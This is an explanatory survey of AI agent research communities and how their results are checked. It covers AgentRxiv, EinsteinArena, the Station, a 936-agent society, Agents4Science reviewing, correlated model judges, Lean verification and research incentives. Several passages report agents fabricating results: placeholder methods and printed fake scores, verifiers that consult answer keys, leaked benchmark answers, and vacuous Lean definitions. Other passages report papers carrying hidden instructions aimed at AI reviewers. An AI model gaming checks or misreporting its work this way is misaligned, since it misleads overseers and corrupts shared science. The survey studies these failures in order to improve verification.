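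Furman and Stern found that scientists deposited materials from articles that would have been well cited anyway. But depositing the materials increased later citations further, and the increase grew with time. The delay between publication and deposit makes this much better evidence of an effect than a simple comparison of articles with and without deposited materials. Citations are a rough measure of use, since an author can cite a paper without building on it.

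For agents, the equivalent materials are code, data, partial solutions and formal proofs. Prove2Me provided both things a resource centre does. An agent could use a published theorem directly in its own work, and Lean had certified the proof.

### Agent laboratories that read one another's papers

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, tested how a shared record affects agents by taking it away. They built a preprint server, a site for posting papers before peer review, for automated "laboratories". Each laboratory was a team of agents that read earlier work, ran experiments and wrote a report. The laboratories were asked to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to raise its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The agents ran on o3-mini, and both models are now long out of date.

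In the first experiment, a single laboratory wrote 40 papers one after another. Before each one, it read five of its own earlier papers and five by people. The best score rose from a baseline of 70.2% to 78.2%. The researchers then repeated the procedure but let the laboratory read only papers by people. Progress nearly stopped after about ten papers, with best scores of 73.4% and 73.8%.

This is what one would expect if a record lets gains accumulate. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference is 22 to 24 questions out of 500 and comes from very few runs. Each figure is also the best of many attempts on the same questions, so luck has probably raised it somewhat. Because the laboratory was reading its own papers, the experiment tests memory more than exchange.

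To test whether sharing papers helps, Schmidgall and Moor ran three laboratories at once, each able to read the others' papers as soon as they appeared. The three averaged 78.7%, and the best reached 79.8%. Three further runs, with one laboratory working at a time, averaged 77.4%. Reading other laboratories' papers therefore added about 1.3 percentage points, or six or seven questions, whereas a laboratory reading its own papers had gained more than four points.

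The three parallel laboratories reached 76.2% faster, after seven papers instead of the 23 the single laboratory needed. But if the seven papers are per laboratory, the three had written about 21 in total, so they saved time but not much work. Together they cost $279.60, compared with $92.00 for the laboratory in the first experiment, partly because they sometimes unknowingly tried the same idea.

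### Open problems and public partial results

The laboratories on AgentRxiv had identical instructions and the same operator. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform with a shared record that anyone's agents can use. It opened in March 2026 with mathematical problems of finding the best possible construction, such as the tightest packing of circles in a square. Each problem has a leaderboard, a discussion board and a program that scores solutions. Agents can download the leading solutions and start from them, so they share constructions as well as descriptions.

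By May, agents had set new records on 11 of the platform's 15 problems. Some improvements were tiny, such as the record for packing 21 circles in a rectangle, which changed only in the seventh decimal place. The largest advance was on the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11. For about 40 years, the best construction in 11 dimensions had 582 spheres. A mathematician then raised the number to 592, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, found 593.

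EinsteinArena asked for 594 spheres and scored each attempt by how much they overlapped, so that agents could see how close they were. For a time, several agents made small improvements to one arrangement, whose overlap stayed at about 0.156. A group called alpha_omega_agents then posted a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. Others refined it, and an agent called KawaiiCorgi simplified the calculation in a way that reduced the error to almost zero. The agent then noticed that certain quantities in the solution were very close to whole numbers, rounded them, and obtained an arrangement with no overlap.

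The step from 594 to 604 was less spontaneous, because the researchers had agents extend the result. These agents reached 600 fairly easily with the rounding method. They then found that all the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared 496 points, searched a wider class of arrangements with a similar structure, and reached 604.

Bianchi and colleagues did not compare EinsteinArena with a version in which the same agents worked separately. Whether sharing helped cannot be judged from records alone, since isolated systems set records too. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports a bound for another of the arena's problems, the first autocorrelation inequality, that led the public leaderboard when the paper appeared in October. It improved on the arena's May record by about sixty times as much as that record had improved on the previous one. AgentDiscover uses very little machinery to direct its search. In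 one comparison, it also did better on every task than *CORAL*, a system whose agents work together through a shared memory. Differences between the underlying models may explain part of this. The arena's solutions are also public, so anyone competing there may have learned from them.

### A literature without a coordinator

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) presents a simulated research community in which agents write the literature themselves. The community has "rooms" for experiments, mail, papers and so on. Agents choose their own topics, and no central program directs them.

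The version in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* has six agents at a time, running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent stays for at most 150 rounds, and its private notes pass to its successors. New agents spend their first 20 rounds cut off from the others, which may help them form their own ideas before they see what the others are doing. After that, they can read the papers in the archive.

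Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, gave the Station 12 construction problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two further case studies. The agents found something new on five problems:

- a new infinite family of finite-field Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction in a number system with finitely many elements
- new exact arrangements of 604 spheres for the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, matching the number that EinsteinArena had reached
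- a record for a version of the Kakeya needle problem, which asks how small an area can hold needles pointing in many directions
- a record for the sign uncertainty problem, which concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop changing sign
- a much better lower bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem

They also found new infinite families for book Ramsey numbers, a topic in the study of networks. EinsteinArena's agents had improved the upper bound on the minimum overlap problem, so the two groups were narrowing the range of possible values from opposite ends. The Station's agents also proved theorems explaining how some of their constructions work. These proofs make the results much easier to build on than a list of coordinates, which someone would first have to decipher.

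Wesley compared these results with earlier mathematics, which shows that they are new but not that the agents needed an archive to find them. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* comes closer to a controlled test. Its agents had to rediscover the findings of three recent machine learning papers without seeing them. They recovered 62.7% of the findings, compared with 15.4% for a group under a lead agent and at most 20.6% for a system that follows a planned search. All the systems had the same total time for experiments, but they differed in many ways besides whether they had an archive.

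The researchers also ran the Station on one of the papers without the supervising agent that discourages the others from changing topic and without the regular prompts for agents to reconsider their work. The recovery rate fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. This was still about three times the best score of the other systems on that task, so other parts of the Station must account for much of its lead. These may include the archive, the mixture of models and the inherited notes, but the researchers did not test the Station without the archive.

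### False results in the record

Some AgentRxiv papers contained invented results. When an experiment's code failed, the agents' repair tool sometimes deleted the method they were supposed to test and left a placeholder, or wrote code that printed plausible scores without running the experiment. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the laboratory's selection process made this worse, because it scored draft reports and probably favoured those with higher results.

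The researchers checked the code and output by hand before counting any score. But other laboratories could read papers as soon as they were uploaded, and the search tool ranked papers by how closely their text matched a query. A convincing false paper on the right topic would therefore rank as highly as a true one. A human scientist might notice that a result looks too good, but another instance of the model that wrote the paper may well miss the same signs.

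Where automatic checking is possible, it removes many of these errors. Left to Solve, an open platform for mathematics agents, accepts a proof only if a proof checker verifies it. The platform lists 57,410 open problems, but only 1,939 are stated in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Scoring programs can also be wrong. Bianchi and colleagues had to raise the precision of their kissing-number checker to 80 digits because overlaps between spheres could be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect. Without that change, other agents could have built on an invalid solution.

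### More text than anyone can read

Iaria and colleagues observe that papers are now cheap to obtain, and that the main difficulty is picking out the important ones among millions. Agents produce text so fast that a single project can have this problem. In the Station, an agent must summarise its work and start afresh when its context approaches about 300,000 tokens. The 1,000 agents that Martin and colleagues used to re-prove Fermat's Last Theorem wrote roughly two billion tokens, enough to fill that context more than 6,000 times. ProofAtlas, a site where agents collaborate on mathematics, advertises 770,000 "investigation lines" and nine finished outcomes.

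Every system therefore has to choose what its agents see. AgentRxiv retrieved five papers at a time. Left to Solve gives each agent a brief on what people already know about its problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira had their agents collect papers in a local folder and told them to find results not already in the folder or the wider literature. They repeated the collection whenever the agents noticed gaps. This selection keeps r low, but an agent cannot easily tell when a summary omits something important. A group whose members all work from the same poor selection may be worse off than one whose members search for themselves.

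Failures are especially hard to store usefully. EinsteinArena keeps each agent's successive best solutions and discards its lower-scoring ones, so a failed idea is recorded only if an agent writes about it on the discussion board. Bianchi and colleagues warn that a thread full of unexplained failures is just noise. Left to Solve has a public "graveyard" that lists every attempt an agent handed back and why. ProofAtlas links useful failures to the claims they concern.

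Records of failed attempts also go out of date, unlike correct proofs, because a failure may only mean that the model was too weak or stopped too soon. Agents that treated Anthropic's early failures with Fermat's Last Theorem as proof of a dead end would have given up on something achievable. A useful entry would therefore include the model, the budget and the step at which the attempt failed.

### Whether later work really depends on earlier work

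Citations between papers don't show that research is cumulative, because each paper might have come out the same without the others. Schmidgall and Moor found that their agents' better methods had some new elements but were mainly variations on existing techniques. The most successful method asked a model to reason in several ways and combined the answers, much as earlier human work had done. In a population of 936 agents, chains of citations stayed shallow.

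The kissing-number result is better evidence that later solutions built on earlier ones. Bianchi and colleagues inferred which solutions descended from which by measuring their similarity, which can be coincidental. But here the later solutions kept the pattern of contacts in the arrangement from alpha_omega_agents, across 17,088 pairs of spheres, and KawaiiCorgi's method started from that arrangement. It is hard to see how those agents could have arrived at the same pattern independently.

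Access to earlier work also doesn't ensure that agents use it. When the Station ran without its supervisor and regular reflection, agents still had the archive but were less likely to build on earlier discoveries. They still identified concepts inside the system they were studying, but seldom tested whether changing those concepts changed the system's behaviour. Much of the drop in the Station's score was in tests of this kind, which depend on earlier results.

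Operators could measure how much an agent's work depends on a particular paper much more directly than historians can. Iaria and colleagues relied on a world war to study a similar dependence in people. Operators can log every paper an agent opens, save the agent's state beforehand, and run it again with one paper missing. If it reaches the same result with the same amount of compute, the paper contributed little, however often other agents cite it.

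## Checking results by review and replication

Agents that build on a shared record also build on its mistakes. Human scientists look for mistakes mainly through peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before a journal publishes it, and replication, in which someone repeats a study to see if the result holds. Reviewers miss most errors, and in several fields only about half of published findings replicate, so agents could match human checking without being very good at it.

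### How many errors reviewers find

Researchers have tested peer reviewers by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many each reviewer reports. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, received one of two kinds of training or none. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, reviewers in trials of this kind found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and training helped little. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, similarly concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. It also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods and results.

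Journals usually ask for more than one review, which helps catch more errors. If three reviewers each independently found 30% of the errors, together they would find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because an error that one expert misses is often hard for others to see.

### How often published findings replicate

Reviewers can find only the mistakes that show in a manuscript. A study can look sound and still report an effect that arose by chance, and the best way to check is to repeat it with new data. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* gives the results of two well-known efforts to do this. In psychology, 97% of 100 original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, one that would seldom arise by chance if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications found a significant effect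 in the same direction. In experimental economics the figure was 61%, but that project covered only 18 studies, so a single study changes the figure by more than five points.

A much larger project has since produced a figure between these two. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the same standard, 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the claims replicated. Most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time, so small samples do not explain the failures. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage is normal when a project selects only positive results, because lucky results are overrepresented among them.

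Replication rates vary between fields and places. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* puts the rate in that field at 28%. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* reports a rate of 56% in the United States, where researchers had done most of the original studies, and between 41% and 50% in France, Switzerland and India.

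A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was wrong. When Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different definitions of success to their data, the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. In their reanalysis, *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) found that one original study and one replication of typical size often do not contain enough information to determine whether the original finding was wrong.

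Repeating only the analysis, using the original data, takes less work. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that researchers who tried this with 143 papers reproduced 74% of the results at least approximately and 54% precisely. These figures were 91% and 77% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 38% and 11% when the researchers had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources. But data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers the project assessed.

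Agents that work entirely on computers can save their code and data automatically, and other agents can rerun the code without giving up months of a career for work that earns little credit. This should make it easier for agents than for people to check results routinely.

### A journal founded by agents

The broadest test so far of how agents check one another's work involved 936 agents in 35 laboratories run by people. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the study, which Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall (who had previously built AgentRxiv with Moor) led. It began with one laboratory and expanded to five, then 35. For twelve weeks, the agents shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. The human operators provided hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers.

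About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. They wrote 936 studies and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. In most of their experiments, they trained or examined language models small enough for other agents to repeat the work. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing them. They made 32 corrections in total, some within hours of announcing a result. Human scientists also correct drafts, but usually without telling anyone, so it is hard to say whether the agents did this more often. The agents were also willing to report failure, and only 22.6% of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis. By contrast, Tyner and colleagues found that about 90% of all the results in a sample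 of 200 human papers were statistically significant. The gap is large, though the two percentages measure different things.

Agents also audited the studies by recomputing the main findings from the saved output, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is a better record than human authors have even when they share their data and code. But such an audit shows only that the paper matches the files, which would contain any fault in the experiment itself.

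In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees read the text of a submission but not its code. When the journal's credit ran out and the referees stopped, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

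- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

The editor warned the other agents. A hundred seconds later, one of them checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

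### Reading a paper and running its code

The journal also tested its text-only referees on 16 flawed drafts and corrected versions of the same papers. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the drafts, a much higher rate than human reviewers achieve with planted errors, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. An editor would therefore have learned almost nothing from the objection about whether a paper still had the flaw.

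The corrected papers disclosed their limitations, and the referees treated these disclosures as defects. Maier quotes the editor as saying that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If a journal relied on such referees, its authors would learn to hide weaknesses.

Testing the referees' criticisms with code made them much more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the data that authors had deposited. Criticisms that the referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. The referees therefore had some sense of which problems mattered, but only about half of their major criticisms overturned the conclusion, and the editor had to run the scripts to find out which.

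The improvement here came from changing what the reviewers could do rather than from better models, so it is a good example of a gain from organisation. However, a fair comparison would also count the computation needed to run the scripts.

Other studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe also suggest that agents check computations well. An agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. In another test, automated checkers with access to a run's logs detected nearly all the execution failures researchers had planted. They were worse at noticing when a paper's description didn't match what its code did.

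### Mistakes about what a result means

The 936 agents were much better at checking numbers than at explaining what they meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. This is a basic statistical mistake, like concluding that a coin is fair because six heads in ten tosses didn't show that it was biased. The agents' journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions.

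Agents also sometimes mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, and called the result a "collapse" of self-improvement. Rerunning the analysis would not have exposed the mistake, because the same saved errors would have produced the same graph. A reviewer had to ask whether something other than self-improvement could have caused the pattern.

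People make such mistakes too, and the Center for Open Science report shows how much an analyst's choices can affect a result. Researchers gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods. Only 34% of the reanalyses came very close to the original result, although 74% led to the same conclusion. A group of agents could try many reasonable analyses of every dataset and report how much the answer changes. That would expose fragile results, but agents that share a mistaken assumption could apply it in every analysis.

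### How the agents' papers compared with human ones

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence on rigour comes from a comparison of 202 agent studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a ten-point scale without seeing who had written them. Maier gives the average differences:

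| Quality | Agent score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Matching claims to the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a set procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. These laboratories also used capable agents and had access to the same server, so running many agents was not enough to make their papers more rigorous.

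The pipeline may explain the first laboratory's success, but laboratories were not randomly assigned to use it. The first laboratory also started before the others and had different operators and research topics, any of which could have affected its scores. To measure the pipeline's effect, researchers would have to give it to a random half of otherwise similar laboratories.

The ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. The Gemini models judged only the text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups tested in the same study failed a simple check using papers with their words scrambled. A paper that described its methods carefully may therefore have scored well for rigour even if the work behind it was poor.

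The researchers also compared novelty more narrowly, within the agents' largest research topic, continual learning, which is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 core studies. Some 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies did no more than diagnose a problem in a test environment the agents had built.

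This comparison favours the human papers, because major conferences had selected them from a larger pool of submissions, while nobody had selected the agents' studies in the same way. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 70 percentage points. Still, the novelty ratings in the blind comparison, which used ordinary preprints, differed by less than half a point.

It is unclear how far one can trust AI judges on novelty. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from those scientists' own papers. Automated judges, including the best models tested, agreed only weakly with these experts, and telling a model to act as a scientist barely helped. A small model trained on the experts' ratings did better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. But the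 experts preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a judge trained to agree with them may undervalue unfamiliar ones.

### AI reviewers at Agents4Science

Human experts and AI reviewers read some of the same papers at Agents4Science, an earlier conference held online in October 2025. Its organisers required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48.

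GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed every submission. They used the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on papers with known human scores. Even so, on a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. If each paper had had only one reviewer, its chances would have depended heavily on which model that was. But an editor can easily correct for a consistently harsh reviewer by comparing each score with that reviewer's usual scores.

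Human experts assessed the 79 papers with the highest AI scores without seeing the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results. No experts read the lower-ranked papers, so the conference could not measure how many good papers the AI reviewers had rejected.

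The AI reviewers were good at finding contradictions within a paper. All three noticed that one submission's abstract did not match its contents, and one reviewer caught a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. Errors were harder to find when doing so required outside information. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, the economist Min Min Fong describes working with an AI that kept giving the wrong date for a change in San Francisco's towing fees. Fong found the mistake by checking the original source.

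The organisers used a separate program to search the web for every reference. It found at least one suspicious reference in about 56% of submissions. They also scanned for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers and found them in two papers, which they did not accept. These simple, specialised checks dealt with problems that a general reviewer could easily miss.

Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who helped review the submissions, told Science News that the papers were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". The models used at Agents4Science are now old, and later ones may well review better. But a year later, the 936-agent study found similarly careful work with few new ideas.

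### Why nine judges can be worth two votes

Agents4Science used three different models partly so that one could catch what another missed. This works only as far as the models make different mistakes. Suppose that each judge's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely it varies, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0, and if they always make the same errors, it is 1. The error of the average of n judges then has variance

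σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent judges it would be σ²/n. A panel of n judges is therefore worth the following number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of nine judges that is worth only two votes has a ρ of about 0.44. Adding judges to such a panel hardly helps, because the formula approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.3, as n grows. At this ρ, three judges are worth 1.6 votes, nine are worth 2.0, and a thousand are worth less than 2.3.

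In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When the models instead chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

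The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time in the main test, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the same models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. A group of agents that treats a unanimous vote as near certainty will accept many errors.

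Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456. With one exception, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. The exception was an unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

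Human panels were more independent. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

The test itself may have produced some of the correlation. Where people disagree about an answer, nine models could share a reasonable interpretation that the majority rejects, and the method would count this as nine related errors. But the correlation was no lower on the test of paired answers, which did not rely on majority opinion. A more important limitation is that the models are older and the tasks are short, so ρ may not be 0.44 when current agents review a research paper.

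The formula also helps explain why running code is so useful. Ten agents reading the same paper may all accept the same plausible explanation, but the output of a program that recomputes the result doesn't depend on how the paper presents it. A group will often gain more from one check of a different kind than from another hundred readers.

### What a Lean proof settles

Lean gives mathematicians an especially independent check. If Lean accepts a proof that uses no unproved assumptions, the formal statement is true unless Lean has a fault. Its core checking program is small so that people can inspect it. Lean rejects an invalid step even if many agents share the blind spot that made them miss it.

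A reader still has to check the proof for unproved assumptions. Lean has a placeholder that lets an author assume a result and prove it later. In one audit that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled relied on this placeholder. These cases are easy to detect because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof.

A statement that does not mean what its author intended is harder to detect. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a group of research agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. A simple shortcut of this kind would be to define a class of objects so narrowly that nothing belongs to it. Any claim about every member of the class is then true, and an agent can prove it in a line. Checking the list of assumptions would not reveal the problem, because the proof is valid and the fault is in the statement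 it proves.

A formal statement can also differ from the intended one by accident. In a formalisation of a result about the motion of particles, Lean accepted a statement about a class of test functions, but a human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the function that is zero everywhere. When researchers used models to translate problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, an automatic filter for changes in meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found further errors among the rest.

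Torres (2026), in issue *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, reports that the theorem stated in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication differs from the version formalised in Lean. Torres also describes mathematicians who want to learn from a proof that Lean has verified but nobody yet understands, and who are trying to extract a readable argument from it.

Comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning usually takes much less work than checking the proof. The first formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, but the theorem concerns only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check its formal statement quickly. The statement of a theorem about newly invented objects takes longer to check, because the reader has to check every definition it depends on.

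An institution can reduce the risk, as Prove2Me did, by preventing the agent that proves a theorem from changing the theorem's statement. This rule would not prevent errors in a statement that was wrong from the start, so another agent or a person still has to read it.

### Checking the checkers

Programs that check results can be faulty. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built software to solve a class of optimisation problems and produce certificates that a separate program could check. The agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 problems. In a later audit, agents found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After they repaired it, only 188 of the earlier results passed. A new run with the repaired software certified 203. None of the original results turned out to be false, but the agents had claimed more certainty than their checks justified.

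Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest measuring the reliability of agent review the way factories measure product quality. Experts would check a random sample of the claims agents had accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat this whenever the models changed. Each field could then decide which kinds of results it would accept on the agents' judgment alone.

Having experts check a random sample of claims suits large populations of agents because the sample size depends on the precision required, and hardly at all on how much the agents produce. If experts check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, whether the agents accepted ten thousand claims or ten million. The scarce human time spent on review would therefore not have to grow with the agents' output.

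The calculation assumes that the experts notice every error in the sample. If they caught only 30%, as reviewers do in trials with planted errors, the same clean result would be consistent with an error rate of just over 3%. The experts in an audit should therefore run the code and repeat the analyses, and the organisers should plant some errors to find out how many the experts miss.

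## Deciding who works on what: credit, grants and incentives

Whether a group repeats a study or starts a new project, it uses computation that could have gone to other work. Somebody has to choose among possible projects, usually before anyone knows which will succeed. In human science, funders make some of these choices by awarding grants. Scientists make many of the others, partly by considering where they are likely to win credit.

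### Ten researchers and two methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better when some of its members pursue the method that everyone thinks is less likely to work. In his example, chemists can look for the structure of an important molecule by studying X-ray photographs of it or by guessing and building models. Everybody agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so every reasonable chemist uses them and nobody builds models.

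This is a poor use of chemists if each extra person on a method adds less than the one before. Kitcher describes such diminishing returns with the formula

p(n) = p (1 − e^(−kn))

where p(n) is the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers, p is its chance with unlimited researchers, and k is how quickly effort pays off. Suppose there are ten researchers, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and k is 0.3 for both. Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that at most one of the methods can succeed, so their chances can be added together.

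| Using X-rays | Building models | X-rays succeed | Models succeed | Structure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 47.5% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 43.9% | 17.8% | 61.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 41.7% | 21.0% | 62.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 38.8% | 23.3% | 62.1% |

The best split gives the group a 62.7% chance of success, compared with 47.5% when everyone uses X-rays. The tenth X-ray researcher adds only 0.9 percentage points, whereas the first model builder would add 7.8. Even if model building had only a 4% chance of success with unlimited researchers, moving one person to it would help slightly.

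Kitcher's historical examples include continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

Ambition can produce almost the same division of labour. Suppose the researchers care only about winning a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. If seven people work on X-rays and three build models, each X-ray researcher has a 6.3% chance of the prize, which would fall to 5.2% if they switched to models. Each model builder has a 5.9% chance, which would fall to 5.7% if they switched to X-rays. Nobody gains by switching, so the group stays at seven and three, and its chance of finding the structure is only one percentage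 point below the best possible.

Real science gives most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, and little to others who were close behind. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) explains this rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes to benefit society as much as possible. In the example, chemists leave X-rays because they would have to share the prize there with many others. If everyone who used the successful method received full credit, a chemist who left nine colleagues on X-rays would cut their own chance of credit from 47.5% to 7.8%.

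Prizes work less well when a method needs many people before it makes any progress. One person who leaves the X-ray group achieves almost nothing, so everybody may stay even though it would help if several people moved together. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move several researchers at once.

The argument also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the case for rewarding priority depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If about half of findings fail to replicate, as in the social and behavioural sciences, a second team that reaches the same result has done valuable work, but the priority rule gives it little or no credit.

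### Whether copies of one model need incentives

An operator can tell agents what to work on. In the example, the operator could assign six to X-rays and four to models, which is slightly better than the split that prize seekers reach. OpenAI's staff did this when they assigned some groups to try to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to try to prove that they can break down. The agents must be divided somehow, because ten copies of one model with the same evidence will tend to agree on the most promising method, much like Kitcher's reasonable chemists.

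The standard objection to planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people and no central authority can gather it all. Asaria and colleagues apply this to research, where a planner would have to know in advance which questions will be productive.

Wrong estimates may do less harm than this suggests. Suppose the planner has swapped the two estimates, and models really have the 0.5 chance and X-rays the 0.3. The split of six and four still succeeds 60.0% of the time, because agents are working on both methods. The bigger difficulty is that a planner cannot assign anyone to a method it has not thought of, and people often think of good methods only after they have started work. Copies of an AI model all begin with the same knowledge, so a planner running on that model at first knows as much as they do. As the agents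 run different experiments, each learns things that the planner would have to find in a growing number of reports.

A reward can also affect what a group of agents does even if the agents don't want it. If successful agents receive more computation, or if the operator makes more copies of them, their habits will account for a growing share of the work. ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes a similar simulation of human scientists. The modellers rewarded success and let selection determine which behaviour spread, instead of specifying how the scientists behave.

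Selection of this kind can spread bad habits too. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, an account by one of the modellers, reports that competition to be first favoured lower-quality work. Rewarding negative results could do the same, perhaps because a small, careless study often finds nothing.

### Competing for computation in Research City

Research City, the system that Asaria and colleagues described in October 2026, allocates computation through grants. A few hundred of its agents are principal investigators, who each keep the same identity, research approach and record from one project to the next. They belong to laboratories that share a single pool of computation. A human governor issues calls for proposals but does not tell any investigator what to work on. Each call states an aim, a budget and a time limit, and goes through these steps:

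- Every investigator in the invited laboratories decides independently whether to apply. Those who apply write a proposal with a method and a budget, while those who refuse write an argument against doing the work, which the city keeps on record.
- Three judges score each proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and another whether it is a bet worth taking.
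- The highest-ranked proposals receive grants, up to the limit of the call's budget.
- Each successful investigator directs about a hundred agents, who carry out the project and report where every number came from.

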